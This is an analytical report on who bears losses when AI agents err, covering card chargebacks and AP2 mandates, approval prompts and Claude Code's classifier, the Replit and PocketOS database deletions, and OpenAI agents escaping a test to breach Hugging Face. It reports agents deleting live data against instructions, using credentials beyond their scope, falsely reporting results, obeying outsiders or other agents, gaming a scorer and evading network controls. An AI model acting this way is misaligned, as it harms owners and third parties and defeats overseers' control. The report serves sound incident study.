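A cardholder who objects to a charge complains to the bank that issued the card. If the issuer accepts the complaint, it can file a dispute, known as a chargeback, through the card network. The network takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which normally takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides, and the losing bank pays a fee of several hundred dollars.

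The cardholder also has legal rights against the issuer, which don't depend on whether the issuer wins the chargeback. The main deadlines are these:

| Rules | Deadline for the complaint | What the bank must do | Cardholder's usual share of an unauthorised charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit cards (Regulation E) | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | Decide in 10 business days, or refund provisionally and take up to 90 days for a card purchase | Nothing if reported in time, unless a card or code was lost or stolen; then $50, or up to $500 if reported late |
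| US credit cards (Regulation Z) | 60 days after the first statement showing the charge, in writing | Decide within two billing cycles, at most 90 days | At most $50 |
| EU (second Payment Services Directive) | Without undue delay, at most 13 months after the charge | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects fraud by the customer | At most €50, unless the cardholder was grossly negligent or dishonest |
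| Visa chargebacks | Generally 120 days, for the issuer | The merchant's bank generally has 30 days to respond | Not covered |

In a fraud dispute, the issuer usually bears the loss if it authenticated the cardholder, for instance with a code sent to a phone. Otherwise the merchant usually does. Agents don't fit this system well because, as FBT Gibbons explains, they often connect from data centres, which looks suspicious, and can't enter the code that the bank then sends. Card networks therefore want the user to authenticate when instructing the agent. In the European purchases, Visa used passkeys, which let a person approve with a fingerprint or face scan.

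### The $138 shoes

Suppose the shoes cost $118, and delivery and tax bring the total to $138. AP2's maximum applies to the whole payment, so the credential provider should refuse it. The purchase could still go through, for example, if the provider's check is faulty, or if the agent finds the user's card saved in a browser and pays through an ordinary checkout page that doesn't require a mandate.

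If the check was faulty, the signatures are strong evidence that the user allowed at most $120, that the agent's key approved $138, and that the credential provider had both documents before it released the token. If the agent used the saved card instead, the user can still prove the limit, but not that anyone in the payment chain knew about it. To the bank, this looks like an ordinary purchase with the user's card.

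The type of card largely determines who is out of pocket first when a charge is disputed. With a US credit card, it is the issuer, because the user may withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. US debit card users are out of pocket first because the money has already left their account, and they may have to wait up to ten business days for a provisional refund.

The issuer may struggle to recover the money from the shop, which charged its stated price and delivered the shoes. The charge doesn't fit the usual disputes over a wrong amount or a missing parcel, and TinyFish points out that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute category for agents. If the issuer files the dispute as fraud, an honest shop could lose $138 for a mistake it could not have caught.

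### The wrong shoes at the right price

Now suppose the total is $110, but the agent put the product number for a men's size 9 in the mandate instead of a women's, and the user approved it without noticing. The signature counts against the user because it shows that they approved that product number, and the shop's records show that it sold that product.

The user bears this loss first and will probably have to rely on the shop's return policy. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay for the return. If the mandate had listed the women's shoes and the shop had accepted a basket with the men's, the shop would have failed its own check, and the user would have a good claim against it.

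Disputes are harder to settle when the agent's instructions are vaguer. TinyFish gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $500 at travel merchants and books the wrong flight. Visa requires cardholders to define payment instructions and requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days, but these records don't show why the agent chose that flight. The 120 days may also be too short, because an issuer can file a dispute near the end of its own 120-day window, and the merchant needs its records to respond.

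### An agent misled by a web page

In a prompt injection, someone hides text on a web page that an AI model then follows as an instruction. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent this. It treats every agent as a potential attacker and limits the damage an agent can do. A misled agent can spend at most $120 under the mandate, provided that the software stops it from using the same mandate twice. It can buy only the listed goods and, if the mandate names any shops, only from those shops.

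If the attack stays within those limits, it can't be detected from the signatures. The user approved the conditions, the agent signed the basket with its key and the shop signed its statement, just as they would for an honest purchase.

If the page led the agent to a fake shop that sends nothing, the user can dispute the charge like any other customer. The shop's bank then has to repay the money, even if the shop has disappeared. But if someone else's page steered the agent to a more expensive pair from an honest shop, the user has little basis for a dispute under the usual categories. The user bears the loss and could in theory bring a claim against the page's operator, who may be impossible to find.

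### Is a payment above the limit "unauthorised"?

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. A user who keeps the $138 shoes therefore has a weak claim. The definition also excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or code to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

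Under the official commentary on the regulation, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given. If an AI agent counts as the co-worker, the user pays the whole $138. Arguing that software isn't a person may not help, since a bank could reply that the consumer then made the payment with a tool.

FBT Gibbons also think that the user may have no protection in such cases, for example when an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. They regard this gap as unintended, because the rule's drafters assumed that a consumer had either authorised a transaction or not. They report that no regulator has addressed it.

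If the bank received the signed mandate, the user has two counterarguments. First, the user could argue that the mandate gave the bank notice that any payment above $120 was unauthorised. A bank can't know what a customer told a co-worker, but it can read a limit in a mandate. Second, Regulation E requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers, which might include a $138 payment on an instruction capped at $120. Both arguments rest on the wording of the rule, not on decided cases. I find the first more convincing, but neither helps when the agent used a card saved in a browser.

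For credit cards, the test under Regulation Z is whether the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder led others to believe, and state agency law decides whether it exists. A shop that never saw the limit could reasonably think that the agent had authority to pay $138, but a bank that held the mandate would find it hard to claim the same. The dental clinic has less protection than a consumer because Regulation E covers only accounts for personal, family or household use, though the $50 cap on unauthorised credit-card charges generally extends to business cards.

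EU law is more favourable to the user. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is unauthorised if the customer did not consent to it, and consent to spend up to $120 doesn't obviously cover $138. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. Even if the bank proves it, the customer may be able to get a refund if the payment went through the merchant, the customer never approved an exact amount, and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask for it.

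The same directive complicates unattended purchases. For online payments, it generally requires strong customer authentication tied to a specific amount and payee, whereas an open mandate may contain only a maximum amount and a list of shops. Visa presents its passkeys as a way to comply. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

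### Who should bear the loss

Visa's rules, as TinyFish quotes them, make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". There is a reasonable case for this, since the cardholder chose the agent, and people could otherwise disown purchases they simply regretted. But read literally, the clause would also make the cardholder responsible for a $138 payment that Visa's own check should have stopped. The clause can't remove consumers' rights under the US statute behind Regulation E, which doesn't allow them to waive those rights by contract. A bank could therefore owe its customer a refund and have no way to recover the money through the network.

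Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants, considers it largely unresolved how merchant, issuer and agent platform split liability when a dispute goes beyond simple fraud. Its *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* also mentions that a task force at EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, is working on agent payments.

The agent's vendor takes no part in the chargeback procedure unless it also has another role, such as holding the card details. The network can move the loss between the two banks, but it can't make the company whose agent misread the instruction pay. FBT Gibbons advises banks to use their contracts to require AI platforms to cover such losses and allow audits. A single shopper can't obtain those terms, though a large bank may be able to.

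The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, has long argued that Regulation E should protect people whom fraudsters trick into sending money themselves. That argument seems to apply at least as strongly to someone whose agent was tricked. In August 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator responsible for Regulation E, asked who should count as a consumer's representative when accessing financial data, and whether that representative should owe the consumer a duty of loyalty. FBT Gibbons notes that an answer would affect which agents may operate but would not settle who pays for the $138 shoes.

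When an agent overspends, the strongest candidate to bear the loss is the company that received the limit and had a duty to check it before releasing the money. The US Market Access Rule similarly makes brokers responsible for limits on their customers' orders. This principle is less useful in the case of the wrong shoes, where every check worked and the mistake was in the instruction.

### Why the refund can come first

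Card networks can return money before a dispute is resolved because the banks on both sides have already agreed to the networks' rules and continually settle accounts with each other. To reverse a charge, the network debits the merchant's bank, which can usually pay, so it doesn't need to find the merchant or win a lawsuit first. The amount is known from the start, and if the merchant wins the dispute, the network can move the same sum back.

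Stock exchanges normally allow 30 minutes for a request to cancel a trade, while card disputes can begin months after a purchase. Shoes, unlike shares, are rarely resold within seconds, so reversing the payment doesn't disturb a chain of later sales. But merchants may not know for months whether a sale is final, and they can lose both the shoes and the money.

This protection depends on how the agent pays. x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets agents pay with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. These payments settle immediately, and FBT Gibbons points out that x402 gives the buyer no right to a chargeback. AP2 is meant to work with stablecoins as well as cards, so the same signed $120 limit could apply to a payment that no network can reverse.

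Even a card chargeback returns at most the price of the purchase. If the clinic's agent orders the wrong pump, the clinic may get its $740 back, but not the income it lost by sending patients home. A chargeback also can't help if the agent emails the supplier a file of patients' records, because that involves no charge to dispute.

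## Coding and office agents: approval prompts, deleted data and vendor contracts

Coding and office agents edit files, run commands, send emails and change databases, often with the same access as the employee they work for. Most of their work involves no payment that a bank could reverse. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt before each risky step. A user who clicks "approve" grants an exception, because the agent's standing permissions don't cover that step. This is probably the most common exception process for AI agents, and each decision may take only a second or two.

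### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for approval by default before every command and every file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when they can see everything the agent is about to do. About 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions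 that control a computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

An experiment gives better evidence of how closely people check approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with the agent on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

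The testers were working in a practice environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Someone protecting their own company's database might read more carefully. But low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse as they went on. They seem to have become careless in one sitting, while Haryanto's hypothetical manager took a week.

### When software gives the approval

Anthropic's answer is Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI model called a classifier judges whether each action is safe or risky before it runs. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user each time.

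On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Large companies on its Enterprise plan still had to switch it on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

The classifier blocked 937 of the testers' 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they caught only six of the commands it missed. The remaining 110, about one in ten, got past both.

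Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% with auto mode. Both figures rely on an AI model's grading of the harm, and the two groups may differ in other ways because users chose their own mode.

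Anthropic also commissioned outside firms to test the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of harmful actions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without the classifier, so this test is little evidence of what the classifier adds. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has a similar automated reviewer, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version.

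These are a vendor's figures about its own product, but they make it hard to defend the approval prompt as it was. They also weaken the claim that a human decided. The log shows that a particular user approved a command at a particular time, but if about 86% of people approve an obviously dangerous command, that entry is weak evidence that the user understood the command.

With auto mode, there is usually no such entry. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". The user made a general decision earlier, by turning auto mode on or leaving the default alone, or an administrator chose it for the whole organisation. Besanson's Escalation Router, by contrast, would send each doubtful action to a manager.

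Some actions still require a deliberate human step. For example, the classifier should never approve sending a company's secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks, and administrators can add their own prohibitions. A user who still wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Either step is much better evidence that the user made a decision than a click on one of a hundred approval prompts.

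Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that a business and its customers rely on. This advice makes more sense if the classifier handles routine requests, because someone who sees two important questions a day may actually read them. Human reviewers in one study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The study did not test whether fewer requests would help reviewers catch more, although the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests it might.

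### Replit: an instruction to change nothing

Replit sells a service that builds software from descriptions in plain language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and entrepreneur, spent 12 days building an app with its AI agent and wrote about it on social media. He declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission, but the agent then deleted the app's live database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr, the community for software founders that Lemkin runs.

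Lemkin's exact instructions to the agent are uncertain. SaaStr counts 11 all-caps warnings about the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he seems to use the same number for a different order, after the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The technology news site The Stack notes that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

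Whatever its wording, the freeze existed only as text in a conversation. It was not a machine-verifiable constraint, because no software checked the agent's commands against it. Replit could have enforced a freeze by removing the agent's write access to the database. At the time, though, Replit used a single database for both experiments and live data, and the agent needed that access for the experiments. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze in tools like this one. He added that the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

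When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" at empty search results, and in another message called the deletion a "catastrophic failure" (Fortune, 2025). These messages are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an error whether or not the explanation is true.

In a more damaging message, the agent claimed that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version of an app, couldn't bring back the database. Lemkin believed this at first, then tried the rollback, and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation states that the function covers database changes. Lemkin, who had relied on the agent that caused the breach for advice on containing it, later told Fortune that he should have challenged its claim.

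Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days, Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones and keeping the agent out of the live ones by default. Its current documentation, *Production Databases*, still describes this separation. Replit also gave the agent access to its internal instructions on backups and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would provide an enforceable freeze.

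NDTV reported that Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. By 17 July, Lemkin had counted more than $800 in charges on top of his $25 monthly subscription. Like a chargeback, a refund doesn't pay for lost work or data. Because the rollback succeeded, Replit and Lemkin never had to settle what the data was worth.

The Stack doubted that a quickly built test project counted as "production" and asked why anyone would connect an AI agent to data that mattered without robust backups. SaaStr accepts part of the blame because it had never realised that the test and live databases were the same. But Replit had chosen that arrangement and was selling the service to people with no training in software.

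### PocketOS: one deletion, four companies

A deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 involved more suppliers and did more harm. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. AI Incident Database's *Cursor* dates the incident to Friday 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account from the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he wrote while the data was still missing.

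PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A hosting company, Railway, ran the servers for its systems. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy for tests, when it ran into a login problem. It searched for another way in and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the Railway account. Apparently to fix the login problem, the agent used the token to delete a storage volume, which held the live database.

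The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on the volume. The most recent backup PocketOS could find was three months old. When customers came to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

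Railway reports in its published account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), that it restored the database and that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. The deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

Four companies each controlled something that could have prevented the loss or reduced it:

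| Company | What it controlled | Its position, or the complaint against it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, owner and deployer | The task, the project's rules, where it stored the token, its own backups | Crane would never have stored the token had he known what it could do |
| Cursor, vendor of the agent software | The agent's standing instructions and any blocks on commands | Crane quotes documentation that advertises guardrails against destructive actions |
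| Anthropic, developer of the model | How reliably the model follows instructions | Crane left its responsibility for a later post |
| Railway, vendor of the hosting | The token's powers, the delay before deletion, the disaster copies | Abdelwahab: the request carried a valid token, so the system carried it out |

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules warned against destructive commands. But those rules, like Lemkin's freeze, were only text for the model to read. The software checked only whether the token was valid. It was, so Railway's system detected no breach.

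Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane claims that every Railway token was in effect a master key and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the screen for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token for the staging environment alone would have protected the live database. But none of the types Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of task, so a token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have allowed deletion of its data.

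The missing delay is less disputed. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, while the same request from a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to requests from programs, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. One advantage of a delay over another prompt is that it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention at the moment of deletion. Somebody only has to notice within two days, and Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

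Recovering the data didn't undo the disruption on Saturday. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS and could at least complain to it, but the drivers at the counter were third parties to those contracts. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

### Instructions from people who are not the owner

Lemkin and Crane were entitled to instruct their agents. But an office agent that reads email and chat also receives requests from customers, suppliers and strangers, who have no authority to approve exceptions to its limits.

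In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested what happens when such people give the orders. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging services, files and other tools. Four used Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own cloud computer, an email account and access to a chat server. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents normally and also tried to break them.

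The study presents 11 cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, which sometimes gave outsiders access the owner had never intended. Agents also disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. In one case, the researchers impersonated an owner by exploiting the difference between a displayed name and a verified identity. In another, an agent meant to protect a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several times, agents falsely reported that they had finished a task, much as Replit's agent gave a false report about the rollback.

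Other attempts failed. The agents refused to help forge emails, for example, and resisted some efforts to manipulate them. The study shows that agent failures can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and had put no restrictions on the agents' tools. A company that gives an agent a narrower set of tools should see fewer failures. But many people give OpenClaw agents broad access to their own machines.

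Shapira and colleagues suggest that the failures occurred partly because the agents can't reliably recognise when to hand over to a person. They rate the agents at level two on an autonomy scale from zero to five, which means the agents can complete a defined task by themselves but lack this ability. That is a serious weakness in an approval system that relies on the agent to ask. AP2's trusted surface avoids this problem for purchases, and an office agent could use a similar screen for requests to release files or change permissions.

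The researchers don't assign blame for the failures, and they conclude that accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for later harm remain unresolved. They use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, not agents. Suppose a stranger persuades the clinic's office agent to send out a patient's file. The stranger made the request, the clinic or its bookkeeping company connected the agent to an inbox anyone can write to, and the developer trained the model that complied. The researchers call on legal scholars and policymakers to work out who should be held responsible in such cases.

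### What contracts leave to the customer

Until lawmakers or courts do so, much depends on the contract between the vendor and its customer. Contracts for business software, including AI services, commonly contain terms like these:

- The customer is responsible for how it uses the service, which usually includes the access it gives to an agent.
- The vendor doesn't pay for indirect losses such as lost profits, and sometimes not for lost data either.
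- A cap limits the vendor's total liability, often to the fees that the customer paid in the previous 12 months.
- An indemnity commits the vendor to cover certain claims that other people bring against the customer. AI vendors often give one for copyright claims over what their models produce, which is no help with a deleted database.

Suppose a food wholesaler pays $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, for an agent that manages its orders. The agent deletes the order records, and the backups turn out to be useless. The total loss is $2 million. Of this, $1.2 million is the wholesaler's own loss from missed sales and repairs, and $800,000 is the loss of restaurants that received no deliveries and have a valid claim against the wholesaler. The contracts largely determine who ends up paying:

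| Situation | Vendor pays | Wholesaler bears | Restaurants bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler can't prove that the vendor was at fault | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| The vendor is at fault, with no cap and no excluded losses | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The vendor is at fault, with a cap of 12 months' fees | $60,000 | $1,940,000 | $0 |
| The same, and the wholesaler has capped the restaurants' claims at $100,000 in total | $60,000 | $1,240,000 | $700,000 |

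With the cap, the vendor pays 3% of the loss even when everyone agrees that it was at fault. Excluding lost profits doesn't change this as long as the remaining losses exceed $60,000. If the wholesaler lacks the money or insurance to pay its share and goes bankrupt, the restaurants and its other creditors bear part of that share.

A longer chain of suppliers doesn't necessarily help the wholesaler. If a hosting company that charges $1,000 a month was also at fault and has the same kind of cap, it adds at most $12,000. The developer of the model may have no contract with the wholesaler, because the vendor of the agent software buys access to the model and resells it. No cap then protects the developer against the wholesaler, but the wholesaler needs a legal claim that doesn't depend on a contract, and courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses on that basis.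 A restaurant suing the vendor directly would face the same difficulty.

Many legal systems don't enforce liability caps in cases of deliberate wrongdoing, and some don't in cases of gross negligence. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, but a firm that signs up online usually has to accept the standard terms.

Vendors have good reasons for wanting a cap. The customer decides what the agent can reach and knows what is at stake. Railway's system received a request to delete a volume by its ID number, and it had no means of detecting that car rental firms needed that volume on Saturday morning. The customer is also the one who can keep a second copy of the data elsewhere.

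Caps also keep prices down. If 3% of customers each lose $2 million in a year, the average loss per customer is $60,000, which is the entire fee. A vendor without a cap would have to charge far more, even to customers who use the agent only for unimportant tasks. It would also risk many losses at once, because one faulty update can affect every customer on the same day.

A cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent losses. Suppose a safeguard costs the vendor $1,000 a year per customer and lowers the chance of a $2 million loss by one percentage point. It prevents an average of $20,000 in losses a year but reduces the vendor's expected payout under the cap by only $600, so a vendor that considered only its liability wouldn't build it.

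Reputation can make up some of the difference. Replit and Railway both changed their products within about a week, without a court order. But both complaints were public and widely read, and a wholesaler with no online following can't count on the same response.

The argument that customers set the permissions is also weaker when they can't tell what they are allowing. SaaStr didn't know that its test database was the live one, and Crane didn't know that a token for web addresses could delete everything. The argument is weaker still when the vendor's own classifier decides which actions may run. A vendor that sells automated approval could reasonably accept a higher cap for losses that its classifier should have prevented, while the customer remains responsible for access it knowingly gave. But the cap would have to rise a long way to matter. With a cap of five years' fees, or $300,000, the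 wholesaler in the third row of the table would still bear $1.7 million.

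## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: detection, disclosure and the decision to pause

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained passwords and some private data. OpenAI had built the models, given them their task and run the systems they worked in, so it was developer, deployer and owner at once. It therefore had no other company to blame, unlike the four companies that could argue over who should have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

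Two reports published on 26 August describe the incident. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the attack and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

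### The limits on the test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. Each task names one weakness in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking. Three limits remained:

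- The agents had no direct access to the internet. They could download software packages only through an internal service called Artifactory.
- Each agent had to work alone.
- An agent could retrieve the code only through the weakness named in its task.

OpenAI's network controls enforced the first limit until agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to get around the controls. The second limit was weaker than it looked because the agents, which ran on separate virtual computers, all used Artifactory. They shared a login at first, and one agent could leave a note in Artifactory for the others to find.

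The third limit existed only as an instruction. OpenAI's scoring program checked whether an agent had the right code, but not how the agent had obtained it. Some agents had found the published paper on ExploitGym, however, and wrongly assumed that the scorer would check both. Within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the right codes without solving the tasks. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those codes, but METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scorer.

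Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping, so that they don't try increasingly risky ways to finish it.

### Permission from another agent

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, by METR's count, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They developed their own signals to coordinate work, including HOLD, VETO and STOP. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, describes an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and then paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation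 and continued.

The exchange looked like a request for an exception, with a question, a deadline and an approval, but neither agent had authority to approve anything. Shapira and colleagues found a similar weakness in the office agents they tested, which obeyed people who were not their owners. OpenAI is building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

METR counted 533 agents on the message board around the start of the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. A few agents refused to join, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

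METR read the agents' reasoning and found that they had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and had joined it anyway. This corrects an earlier suggestion by Fortune (2026), in late July, that the models may not have considered their behaviour cheating. Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's technical account of the incident and who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

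### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted in the technical report that it missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
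| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call responders | Traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and agents had gained administrator access to it | Security responders | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known route |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory accounts | Security responders | Stopped the ExploitGym runs |

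The decision on 27 June to let the run continue, two weeks before the break-in, is the hardest to explain. OpenAI's responders had investigated and correctly identified both the evaluation and the message board, whereas at Knight Capital staff received 97 automatic emails and nobody acted on them. OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons, but the responders may have thought that hacking was normal behaviour in a hacking test.

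In early July, the responders addressed the fault they had found by removing the shared login from new runs and reporting the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. By that evening they had a new message board.

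OpenAI has since tightened its rules for responding to alerts. Software now reads the models' written reasoning during training and evaluations that involve tools, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default resembles Besanson's SARC design, which refuses a request if nobody answers it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

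According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved these monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the incident is not an independent test of them. An earlier alarm might also have changed little, because one had already reached the right people on 27 June. The rule about what they must do after an alarm seems more important than getting the alarm sooner.

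That rule does not settle who makes some decisions. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, tell affected companies and approve a restart, but its report does not name the people who will have this authority.

### Two companies investigate the same attack

Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, when OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were involved. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

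The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents were still running, and between 13 and 19 July they gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. This activity set off the alert that led to their discovery.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among the files the agents had stored outside the company. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. Neither company could easily have linked the agents to the break-in on its own. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

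OpenAI acted quickly once it had the alert, notifying the victim after one day and the public after two. But notification came nine days after the break-in on 11 July.

Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI first halted the active ExploitGym runs, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still in use, which suggests that a company with many copies of a model needs an inventory of them as well as a way to shut them down.

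The public account also changed. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. Dubach regards such corrections as healthy as long as companies date them.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood into its offices. They spent six days there over three visits and interviewed nine researchers. Mostly with the help of AI, they read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

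The outside investigators had unusually wide access, and it grew during the investigation. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 more, with some overlap. METR estimates that the final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

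However, OpenAI set the scope, and METR agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. That scope excluded the May warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response. The 27 June decision fell within those dates, but none of the questions covered it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who at the company knew what and who could have stopped the run.

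The investigators couldn't run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR states that any important removals are noted in the text. It also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement calls during editing.

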